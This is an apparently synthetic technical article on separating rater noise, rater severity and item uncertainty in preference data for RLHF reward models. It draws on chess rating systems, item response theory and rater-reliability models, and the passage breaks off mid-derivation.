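# Separating rater noise from item uncertainty in Bayesian models of human preference data

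## Preference votes, reward models and the sources of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response from an AI system and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people are asked to choose because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

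People's choices between responses can conflict because raters are careless, because the responses are nearly equal, or because people want different things. Statisticians who rate chess players and score educational tests have long dealt with a similar mixture of skill, difficulty and luck, and their Bayesian models offer a way to separate the causes of disagreement.

### From votes to scores

The basic unit of data is a comparison between two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. A rater, who may be a person or an AI judge, picks the better one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer.

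Behind such choices the standard method supposes a latent reward, a hidden quality score for each response. The difference between the two scores, A's minus B's, is the reward gap, d. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The probability P of a vote for A is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.73 at a gap of 1 and 0.95 at a gap of 3. Solving the formula for d gives the log-odds of a vote for A, ln(P / (1 − P)). Since P depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero.

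To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single score. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected))

where σ is the logistic function from the formula above, r is the network's score and the sum runs over n recorded choices. A choice that the network scores correctly by 3 points adds 0.05 to the sum. A choice that it scores wrongly by 3 points adds 3.05.

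This sum includes few votes per response. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared in more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches each. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared just once, with one other response. The network can score it only by generalising from similar text, so one person's careless votes can affect the scores of responses that person never saw.

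The loss depends on the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not on the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. When several people judge the same comparison, developers often merge their votes into one label before training, by majority or by rank aggregation. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) attributes this practice to current preference tuning in general. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone also reduces graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected".

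The formula also doesn't determine where the randomness in a vote comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that raters are perfectly consistent. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, the share who pick A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. They note that the formula can also be derived by treating each individual judgment as partly random, like the result of a single game of chess. With one vote per rater, both accounts fit the data equally well.

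### Posterior, epistemic and aleatoric

The standard loss produces one best score per response and no margin of error. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown scores before anyone votes, and combines it with the probability of the votes given those scores. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the scores given the votes. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, give each score a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Under that prior, if 14 of 20 raters prefer A to B, the posterior for the gap between their scores centres on about 0.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which leaves roughly one chance in twenty that B is better. If 1,400 of 2,000 raters prefer A, the centre moves to 0.85 and the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

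Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data of the right kind would remove, such as the width of that posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in votes that would remain however many were collected. Someone who knew that the true chance of a vote for A was 0.7 would still guess the next vote wrong three times in ten, and the training loss could not fall below 0.61 per vote, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a 50% chance.

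A posterior covers only the unknowns in its model, so a model that doesn't include rater carelessness can't represent uncertainty about it. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the developer records. A vote may look random to someone who knows only the two responses but be quite predictable to someone who also knows who cast it.

### Fourteen votes to six

In the earlier small case, 20 raters each voted once on the same comparison, 14 for A and 6 for B. The Bradley–Terry fit without a prior is d = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. At least four different situations could have produced this count.

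In the small-gap world, all 20 raters are attentive and want the same things, and A is only a little better than B. Each rater has a 0.7 chance of choosing A each time, so Bradley–Terry is the right model and 0.85 is the right value for the gap d. The developer should keep all the votes, let the reward model learn that the responses are close, and spend the remaining budget on other comparisons. Dropping the six raters who chose B as outliers, or replacing the 20 votes with the single label "A wins", would remove the evidence that the gap is small. If the model has only that label to fit, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite value of d is best.

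In the guessing world, A is clearly better and anyone who reads both responses picks it, but only 40% of the raters read them. The other 60% click at random, and half of their clicks land on A, so its expected share is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes this behaviour with a hidden switch that determines whether the rater judges properly or assigns the label at random. The true gap is now much larger than 0.85, but the votes barely constrain it, since with this much guessing a gap of 3 predicts a 68% share for A and a gap of 10 predicts 70%. (Raters who all follow the gap, but weakly, can produce the same split.) The developer should look for the guessers, for instance with test questions whose answers are known, then discount or replace them and train on a large gap. In a similar world, the raters are diligent but the comparison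 is too hard for most of them, for example two long proofs with one subtle error. More time or expertise might help there, but replacing careless raters would not.

In the taste world, votes contain no noise, and everyone would vote the same way tomorrow. Seventy per cent of people sincerely prefer A, perhaps because it is short, and 30% sincerely prefer B because it is thorough. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the disagreement in two public datasets to such differences in individual preference, not to error. The fitted gap of 0.85 reflects the share of people who prefer A, and it need not match the strength of any single rater's preference.

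How a developer should handle a split in taste depends on what they want to estimate. The options Liu and colleagues list are an average utility, a utility for each subgroup, a utility for each person, and some robust aggregate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) ties the choice to the raters' role. If the raters only extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the designers may treat the six dissenting votes as noise and take the majority. If the raters supply evidence about a community's standards, the developer needs to estimate the 70–30 division itself, which a majority label discards. If the raters have authority as representatives of the public, how to combine their votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule, though a common default, needs to be justified. A developer in the taste world therefore has to decide whom the system should serve, and may do best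 to train separate rewards or have the system ask users which style they want.

Finally, in the small-sample case, the true split differs from the observed 70/30 because of chance variation in a sample of only 20 votes. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.5 to 0.9. Even if the population were equally divided, about 12% of 20-vote samples would be at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 in one direction or the other. In this case, the developer should buy more votes. The standard error falls to 0.05 with 84 votes and to 0.01 with 2,100.

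More votes of the same kind fix only this last problem. Suppose the developer recruits 2,000 more raters from the same pool, each voting once. In the small-gap, guessing and taste worlds, about 1,400 of them choose A, and the Bradley–Terry posterior concentrates near 0.85. That estimate is correct if the gap is small but badly wrong if most raters guess, and its narrow error bar gives the developer no reason to look further.

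Telling the three worlds apart requires data on who cast each vote and how that person votes elsewhere. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of a single vote is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three worlds. The worlds differ in how much of that variance comes from differences between raters and how much comes from variation in each rater's own votes, if that rater could judge the comparison afresh many times.

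| World | Within one rater | Between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.21 | 0 |
| Guessing, always by the same 60% of raters | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Taste | 0 | 0.21 |

The standard loss depends only on the total, and even the division of votes doesn't always identify the cause. If every rater guesses on 60% of occasions, instead of 60% of raters always guessing, the middle row becomes identical to the top one, and the two can be distinguished only by the raters' behaviour on other comparisons. In real comparisons, a few guessers, a modest gap and a minority with different tastes can together produce the same 14 votes.

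### Public datasets with individual votes

Public data of this sort are scarce. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets omit rater identity. Much of the evidence on human raters comes from four datasets, which differ in what an analyst can recover from them.

Zhang and colleagues report that MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four votes on each. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,323 prompts and 227 raters. Of the four datasets, MultiPref is the closest to what a model of raters needs, because it has both individual votes and stable rater identifiers. *RE-PO* (2025) uses these to fit a separate reliability for every rater.

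HelpSteer2, a dataset built at NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*), has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters scored the responses separately on five-point scales, so a preference must be computed by subtracting one score from the other. The original release gave only merged scores and excluded about half of all annotations, partly because raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual scores, three to five per comparison, and restored the high-disagreement cases. The data still lack rater identifiers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses each score's position in the list instead, but this does not identify the raters. Real identifiers might have been of limited help, since Wang and colleagues report that any two raters rarely worked on the same samples.

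PRISM collects feedback from people in many countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and links each person's ratings to a detailed profile. An analyst can follow one participant across many judgments. But participants held their own conversations, so the dataset is much better for studying differences between people than for counting repeated votes on one comparison.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, producing 15,000 ratings with none missing. Because the raters judged prompts rather than pairs of responses, the scores are evidence of how raters differ in general but only indirect evidence about reward gaps. Li and colleagues fit predictions to each rater separately, which requires knowing which scores came from the same person. They promised an anonymised release that includes the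 raters' demographic and psychological traits.

With data like these, an analyst can put the rater back into the model and ask how much of a reward model's uncertainty comes from the responses and how much from the people who judged them. Some error bars may shrink once the model accounts for careless voting, and others may widen because the standard loss treated unreliable votes as good ones.

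## How player ratings and test models separate skill, difficulty and chance

A chess result depends on how strong the two players are and how well each played that day. A mark on an exam question depends on what the student knows, how hard the question is, and luck. Chess federations and testing bodies separate these influences by using each player's results against many opponents and each student's answers to many questions. Their formulas are closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. But a chess game needs no judge and an exam marker has an answer key, while the rater in a preference vote has to decide without one.

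### From Elo to TrueSkill

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, and Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, gave the standard account of it. Each player has one number, R. In the logistic form that most current versions use, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 200-point lead gives an expected score, E, of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. After the game the federation adds K(S − E) to A's rating, where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains 15 points, and the loser drops 15. If the favourite had won, each rating would have moved by only 5 points.

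The 400 in Elo's formula is a choice of units. In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) write the scale as 400/ln(10), or about 174. Dividing every rating by this scale turns the formula into the Bradley–Terry model, so a lead of about 174 points corresponds to a reward gap of 1.

Elo's system stores no margin of error. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this its fundamental weakness, because a rating based on hundreds of games and one based on three receive the same treatment. His own Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, adds a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the uncertainty about a player's strength. As Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, explains, players with a large RD see their ratings move a lot, while their opponents' ratings move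 less. A factor g produces the discount for opponents:

g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400

Before computing the expected score, Glicko multiplies the rating gap by g(RD), where RD is the opponent's rating deviation. In Bradley–Terry units, the luck in a game has variance π²/3, which is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. Uncertainty about the opponent's rating adds q²RD², where q converts rating points to Bradley–Terry units. The factor g is the standard deviation of the luck alone divided by the total standard deviation. It is 0.995 for an opponent with an RD of 30. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues, 2020) gives a newcomer's starting RD as 350, which makes g 0.67.

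The same factor enters the update. A game carries information I = q² g² E(1 − E), and

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + I)

new rating = old rating + (new RD)² × q × g × (S − E)

Suppose a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats another player rated 1500. If the opponent's RD is 30, the winner gains 86 points and the winner's RD falls to 174. If the opponent is a newcomer, the gain is 67 points and the RD falls only to 187, because the same result is harder to interpret when the opponent's skill is less certain.

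Shrinking the gap by a factor below 1 looks like what a weak rater slope would do, but in Glicko the cause is ignorance about the opponent, and g returns towards 1 as the opponent plays more games. Luck on the day needs a term of its own. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, gave it one in the system they built for Microsoft's Xbox Live. Each player has a skill s, about which the system holds a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each game the player produces a performance, drawn from a normal distribution centred on s with standard deviation β. The higher performance wins, so if the skills were known,

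P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 β))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model of paired comparison, whose curve is very close to the Bradley–Terry one. More games reduce the epistemic uncertainty σ but not the aleatoric noise β.

*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) derives Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill as approximations to one Bayesian procedure, which updates a normal distribution over skills after each result and lets skills change over time. Tracking uncertainty did not always improve predictions by much. On one-against-one games from the Halo 2 beta test, Herbrich and colleagues found that Elo picked the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. The gap was wider when each system predicted the fifth of games that the other rated most even. Elo was wrong on 40.6% of these and TrueSkill on 30.8%, though the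 two sets contained different games.

### One vote from two different raters

A single TrueSkill update shows what the noise term does. Two new players meet, each with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. Herbrich and colleagues set β at half the starting σ, or 4.17. Suppose that draws are impossible and A wins. The calculation first adds up all the variance in the difference between the two performances:

c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6, so c = 13.2

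Next it measures how surprising the result was. With t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c, the correction is V = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the normal density. V is large when an underdog wins and near zero when a strong favourite does. Here the means are equal, so t = 0 and V = 0.80. The winner's mean and variance become

new μ_A = μ_A + (σ_A²/c) V = 25 + 5.27 × 0.80 = 29.2

new σ_A² = σ_A² (1 − (σ_A²/c²) V(V + t)) = 69.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.64) = 51.8

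The winner's new deviation is therefore 7.19. The loser falls to 20.8 with the same deviation.

Doubling β to 8.33, with everything else unchanged, raises the total c to 16.7. The winner's rating then rises only to 28.3, and the deviation falls only to 7.64.

In preference data, A and B are two responses and the game is one rater's comparison of them. A response's performance is how good it seems to that rater on that occasion, and β is the size of the rater's errors. Doubling β then represents the same vote for A coming from a rater whose errors are twice as large.

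| Rater's noise β | Mean of A after the vote | Deviation of A | Chance that A really is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 6.88 | 100% |
| 4.17 | 29.2 | 7.19 | 85% |
| 8.33 | 28.3 | 7.64 | 75% |
| 16.67 | 27.1 | 8.06 | 65% |

The last column is calculated exactly from the model, without TrueSkill's approximations. A developer who assumes β = 4.17 for every rater will be 85% sure after a vote from the noisier rater, when that vote justifies only 75% confidence.

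The rater's noise also matters more as the responses become better known. For new responses, doubling β cuts the winner's move by only about a fifth, because most of c comes from uncertainty about the responses. If both responses have deviations of only 2, doubling β cuts the move by nearly half, from 0.49 to 0.26.

After the update, TrueSkill stores the ratings of A and B as if they were independent. Duffield and colleagues describe this approximation as nearly universal, because tracking every correlation among many players takes too much computation. It needs care with preference data, because a vote gives information about the difference between A and B but none about whether both are good or both bad. With β at 4.17, the exact standard deviation of the gap after the vote is 8.3, but adding the two stored variances gives a standard deviation of 10.2, which is nearly a quarter too high.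 This matters little to a player looking up one rating, but it matters more for a reward model, whose data are about gaps.

### Questions as opponents

The simplest test model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ(·) is the logistic function again. Set θ = R_A/174 and b = R_B/174, and Elo's expected score becomes the Rasch formula. The opponent is the test question. A player rated 1900 is a hard question, one rated 1200 is an easy question, and a win is a correct answer. The difference lies in who meets whom: a chess player is sometimes the student and sometimes the question, but in an exam no question ever faces another question.

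Under the Rasch model every question separates strong from weak students equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each question a discrimination w:

P(correct) = σ(w(θ − b))

At w = 2, a student one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit below it has a 12% chance. At w = 0.3 the chances are 57% and 43%, so the answers are weak evidence of either student's skill. The question's wording may be confusing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies this idea to more than 5,000 safety-benchmark questions answered by 192 language models, and reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance on the whole set.

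Essays and spoken answers need someone to score them, and scorers differ in how strict they are. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), gives each rater a severity λ. For a score on an ordered scale it sets

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the work, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion in question (say, coherence), and τ_k is the threshold between category k − 1 and category k. Suppose θ − δ − τ_k is 0.5. A rater of average severity who is choosing between those two categories picks the higher one 62% of the time, and a rater with severity λ = 1 picks it 38% of the time for the same work. The model can attribute the difference to the rater because the same rater also scores other people's work, and other raters score this piece.

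A model can separate essay quality from rater harshness only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one group scores only the first hundred essays and another group only the second hundred, a lower average in the second set could mean worse essays or harsher raters, and collecting more scores in the same way won't show which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five ratings for each output, but stress that repeated ratings aren't enough without overlap.

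### Three places for the rater

The rules of chess decide who won a game, whereas a preference vote depends on the rater as well as on the two responses being compared. A multiple-choice exam also has a marker, but the marker only compares each answer with a key. Preference data has no key, so the developer must estimate which response is better from the same votes used to estimate how good the raters are.

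A statistician can put the rater into these models in at least three places. One is the noise term. Give rater j a personal β_j, and each vote moves the scores by an amount suited to the person who cast it. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, do something similar for programming contests: they let organisers choose β for each contest, and suggest more noise for shorter ones. In logistic form the model is

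P(rater j prefers A) = σ(a_j (r_A − r_B))

where r is a response's latent quality and a_j is the rater slope, which halves when the noise doubles. It is also the two-parameter test model, with response A as the student, response B as the question and the rater supplying the discrimination. Writing the model with a slope adds one possibility that a standard deviation can't represent, since a_j can be negative for a rater who consistently picks the worse response.

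A test model can instead treat the rater as the examinee and each comparison as a question, which the rater has some ability to answer correctly. *Statistical Assessment for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) models AI judges this way on three sets of judging tasks (MT-Bench, JudgeBench and LLMBar). The approach suits comparisons with a checkable answer, such as which of two proofs is valid. Without an answer key, the model must also estimate which response is better.

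The examinee model also fits very hard comparisons poorly. As difficulty rises, the Rasch formula sends the chance of a correct answer towards zero. This suits a question like "prove this theorem", but a rater who can't tell two responses apart and clicks at random is right half the time. Test designers account for guessing on multiple-choice questions by adding a floor to the formula, which would be 0.5 for two options. The slope model doesn't need a floor, since it already gives 0.5 whenever the gap or the slope is zero.

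The third way to model the rater is as a separate facet, as in the many-facet Rasch model. Each rater has a severity that shifts all their scores up or down. Whether severity matters depends on the kind of data the developer collects.

### Severity cancels in votes but not in scores

Suppose rater j is strict and mentally takes λ_j off every response. The chance of a vote for A is then

σ((r_A − λ_j) − (r_B − λ_j)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

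Severity disappears, whatever its size. A developer who has only pairwise votes can't estimate it and doesn't need to.

When developers compute preferences from separate scores, as they must with HelpSteer2, they remove rater severity only if the same rater scored both responses and both scores stay clear of the ends of the scale. For example, suppose response A deserves 5 on a seven-point scale and response B deserves 4.5. If a strict rater who takes off a point scores A and a rater of average severity scores B, A gets 4 and B gets 4.5, so the worse response comes out ahead. If the strict rater had scored both, subtracting one score from the other would have recovered the correct gap of 0.5. But a lenient rater who gives both responses the top mark hides the gap, even though the same person scored both.

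The largest severities reported here are those of AI judges. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 2,377 student essays, each at least three times. On the 977 Portuguese essays, which have a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores correlated about equally with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change a correlation. On the English essays, the spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

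We can use Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores to estimate how much judge-related variance a pairwise design would remove. Differences between essays answering the same prompt account for 56.7% of the variance, and the judges' overall severity accounts for 16.7%. Disagreement between judges about particular essays adds 14.3%, and variation when a judge scores the same essay again adds 7.8%. The small remainder relates to the prompts. If two different judges each score one essay of a pair, about 41% of the variance in the difference between the scores comes from the judges. If one judge scores both, severity cancels out and the figure falls to about 28%, all of it from rater noise or disagreement about particular essays.

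Sunkavalli's attempt to correct the scores supports the same conclusion. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error was presumably due to flaws in the human reference scores, which came from online essay-correction platforms.

How severely people rate can also affect conclusions about AI systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on four seven-point scales. For summaries rated by at least two people, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most raters' severity was near zero, but three were consistently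 lenient and three tended to be severe.

One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale, which testing specialists call centrality. The model detects this by giving each rater separate thresholds. When a rater's thresholds lie far apart, work of widely varying quality gets middling scores. Centrality makes real differences look small in scored data, but it needn't affect a vote, since a person who never awards a 1 or a 7 can still tell which of two summaries is better.

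The adjustment changed the ranking of the summarisers. On raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of news article ranked above the best model trained with human feedback. A test model without rater terms reversed their order, and adding rater severity and centrality changed the ranking further. Some of the reordering therefore came from replacing raw averages with a latent scale rather than from correcting for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each summariser because they couldn't estimate a joint version, so the comparison depends on how comparable the separate scales are.

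Sunkavalli looked for a comparable effect on rankings of the AI judges. Removing severity made some adjacent judges swap places when ranked by agreement with human scores, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 on the agreement measure, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.107. Severity matters when a score has to clear a pass mark, but its effect on rankings depends on whether the same raters scored everything. In Sunkavalli's main analysis, every judge scored every essay.

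### Rater effects that survive subtraction

Severity cancels because it is the same for both responses. An effect that applies to only one side still affects the vote. One example from sport is home advantage, which Szczecinski and Tihon mention as a common addition to rating models. The equivalent in preference data is a rater's tendency to favour whichever response appears first. The chance of a vote for A then becomes σ(d + h), where h is positive when A is shown first and negative when it is shown second.

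Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays, using one human rater to sort the essays by quality and a second to measure the judges' errors. On two sets, all 11 judges tested were harsher towards good essays than towards weak ones, relative to the second rater. Such a judge's scores for good and weak essays are closer together than the human's, and subtracting a fixed severity from them does not widen the gap. In a pairwise model, the judge would appear to have a low slope. The third set did not show this pattern and the fourth showed the reverse, so a correction learned on one kind of text may not suit another.

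A rater's severity may also depend on the subject. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale of hatefulness that earlier researchers had built from the judgments of 11,143 people. Severity on this scale means reluctance to call a comment hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median person. If each model's severity were the same for every comment, it would cancel out when the model chose the more hateful of two. But severity also shifted with the group targeted. It was lower for comments about Muslims in all nine models and generally higher for comments about gay people. Of 126 such shifts, 82 were statistically significant. When two comments target different groups, these shifts affect the choice, and a statistical model with one severity per rater would include them in its estimate of the difference between the comments.

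Sachdeva and Boudol also found that agreement is a poor test of whether a scale works. The nine models agreed closely on how far comments called for violence, but their thresholds on that question were out of order, which suggests they weren't using the five answer options as a graded scale.

Some items leave larger errors than others even after a many-facet model has accounted for quality, severity and thresholds. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined whether these are the same items for people and AI judges. They fitted the model separately to scores from eight human raters and from 17 small and medium-sized language models, all on the same 1,600 news summaries and four criteria. The two sets of estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37. For each summary and criterion, they then averaged the gap between the scores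 given and the scores predicted by the fitted model, which they call residual hardness. The correlation between residual hardness for people and for AI judges was only 0.15.

When the comparison was restricted to the three expert humans and the larger language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Some of that weakness is expected, because an average of only three or eight errors is a noisy measurement. Noise explains the differences between criteria less easily. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, where "hard" means above the group's own median. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people.

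Applying models from human testing to AI judges carries a further risk. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often don't meet the conditions of human testing for which statisticians developed the standard methods. A school exam may have thousands of students, while these studies had nine, 12 and 17 AI judges. That can be enough to estimate each judge's severity, since every judge scored hundreds or thousands of items, but it is weak evidence about AI judges in general. A developer who adds a new judge would have to measure that judge's severity and errors too.

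## Estimating each rater's reliability from pairwise choices

A rater's severity cancels when they compare two responses, so a developer with pairwise votes mainly needs to know how closely each rater's choices follow the reward gap between the responses. A rater may respond only weakly to the gap, guess on some comparisons, or sometimes give the opposite of the right answer. Each possibility has its own formula, and the developer can fit any of them without an answer key by comparing each rater's votes with everyone else's. But a reliability estimated this way measures agreement with the other raters, even if they are wrong.

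### Weak slopes, random guesses and flipped answers

The slope formula from the previous section multiplies the reward gap by the rater's slope:

P(rater j prefers A) = σ(a_j d)

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, call this the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce (HBTL) model. A slope of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Several newer methods use the same formula and differ mainly in how they fit it. Recent work still uses HBTL as a baseline, for example *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

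The guessing formula treats attention as all or nothing. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, suppose that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_j and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

P(rater j prefers A) = q_j σ(d) + (1 − q_j)/2

They call their model BBQ, for Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 for crowdsourced work, is older than either. In this model the rater forms a Bradley–Terry preference, reports it correctly with probability h_j, and otherwise reverses it:

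P(rater j prefers A) = h_j σ(d) + (1 − h_j) σ(−d)

Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), the right-hand side equals (2h_j − 1)σ(d) + (1 − h_j). Setting q_j = 2h_j − 1 turns this into the guessing formula. A rater who reverses 20% of answers therefore produces each vote with the same probability as one who guesses on 40% of comparisons, because half of the guesses match the answer the rater would have given. The equivalence holds for h_j between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, q_j would be negative, which BBQ doesn't allow, so only Crowd-BT can describe a rater who usually reverses the answer.

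That leaves two different curves to choose between. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the better response.

| Reward gap | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Slope a = 0.5 | Guessing q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The last two columns differ by less than 0.01 at a gap of 1 and by 0.14 at a gap of 4. A rater with a low slope gets almost everything right once the comparisons are easy enough, but a rater who guesses half the time never does better than 75%. An analyst who already knows the gaps would typically need about 50 votes at a gap of 4 to get odds of 20 to 1 that a rater has a slope of 0.5 and isn't a guesser. At a gap of 1, the analyst would need around 30,000. In practice, analysts need easy comparisons to tell the two kinds of rater apart, because a dataset made up of close calls contains almost no evidence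 either way.

The choice of formula also affects the scores. Suppose the estimated gap is 4 and one of these raters votes for the worse response. The vote's pull on the gap is the rate at which its log-probability changes with the gap, which is 0.44 in the slope model and 0.03 in the guessing model. The pull is weaker in the guessing model because, under that model, such a vote is much more likely to be a random click than a real preference. A few careless clicks on easy comparisons will therefore shrink the large gaps in a slope model but barely change them in a guessing model. However, if the rater had noticed a real flaw, the guessing model would give almost no weight to the most useful vote in the set. A model can include both parameters, but it then needs easy comparisons to estimate the guessing rate and harder ones to estimate the slope.

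### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

To judge the raters, an analyst needs to know which responses are better, but working that out requires knowing which raters to trust. Dawid and Skene addressed this circular problem in 1979, for clinicians who disagreed in their assessments of the same patients. They used expectation–maximization (EM), an algorithm that computes the probability of each possible right answer from the current estimates of the raters' error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

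Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, apply the same idea to pairs. Each comparison has a hidden correct answer, and each rater has their own probability of getting it wrong. Suppose three raters have error rates of 10%, 40% and 40%, and the first votes for A while the other two vote for B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 0.8, even though the majority chose B. Gupta and Narayanan also use measurable features of the objects to predict the correct answer, much as a reward model uses the text of a response.

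In the basic version of this scheme, a comparison has a right answer but no reward gap, so a rater is as likely to err on a lopsided comparison as on a close one. BBQ keeps the alternation and adds the gap. Aczel and colleagues write each response's strength as λ = exp(r), where r is its score, so that σ(d) becomes λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). They give each strength a Gamma prior (over positive numbers) with shape 5 and rate 0.1, and each q a Beta prior (over numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters 10 and 2. The Beta prior has a mean of 0.83, so the model treats raters as fairly reliable until their votes provide evidence against it.

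To see one cycle, suppose a rater currently has q = 0.8 and has cast 40 votes, all on comparisons where the current strengths give the favourite a 95% chance. Thirty votes went to the favourite and ten to the underdog. The expectation step computes the probability that each vote was a real judgment and not a guess. By Bayes' rule this weight is

weight = q y / (q y + (1 − q)/2)

where y is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the rater made. A vote for the favourite gets a weight of 0.76/(0.76 + 0.10) = 0.88, and a vote for the underdog gets 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10) = 0.29. If the comparison had been even, y would be 0.5 and the weight would be 0.8, the same as q. A vote on an even comparison carries no information about whether the rater was guessing.

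The maximization step then updates the rater:

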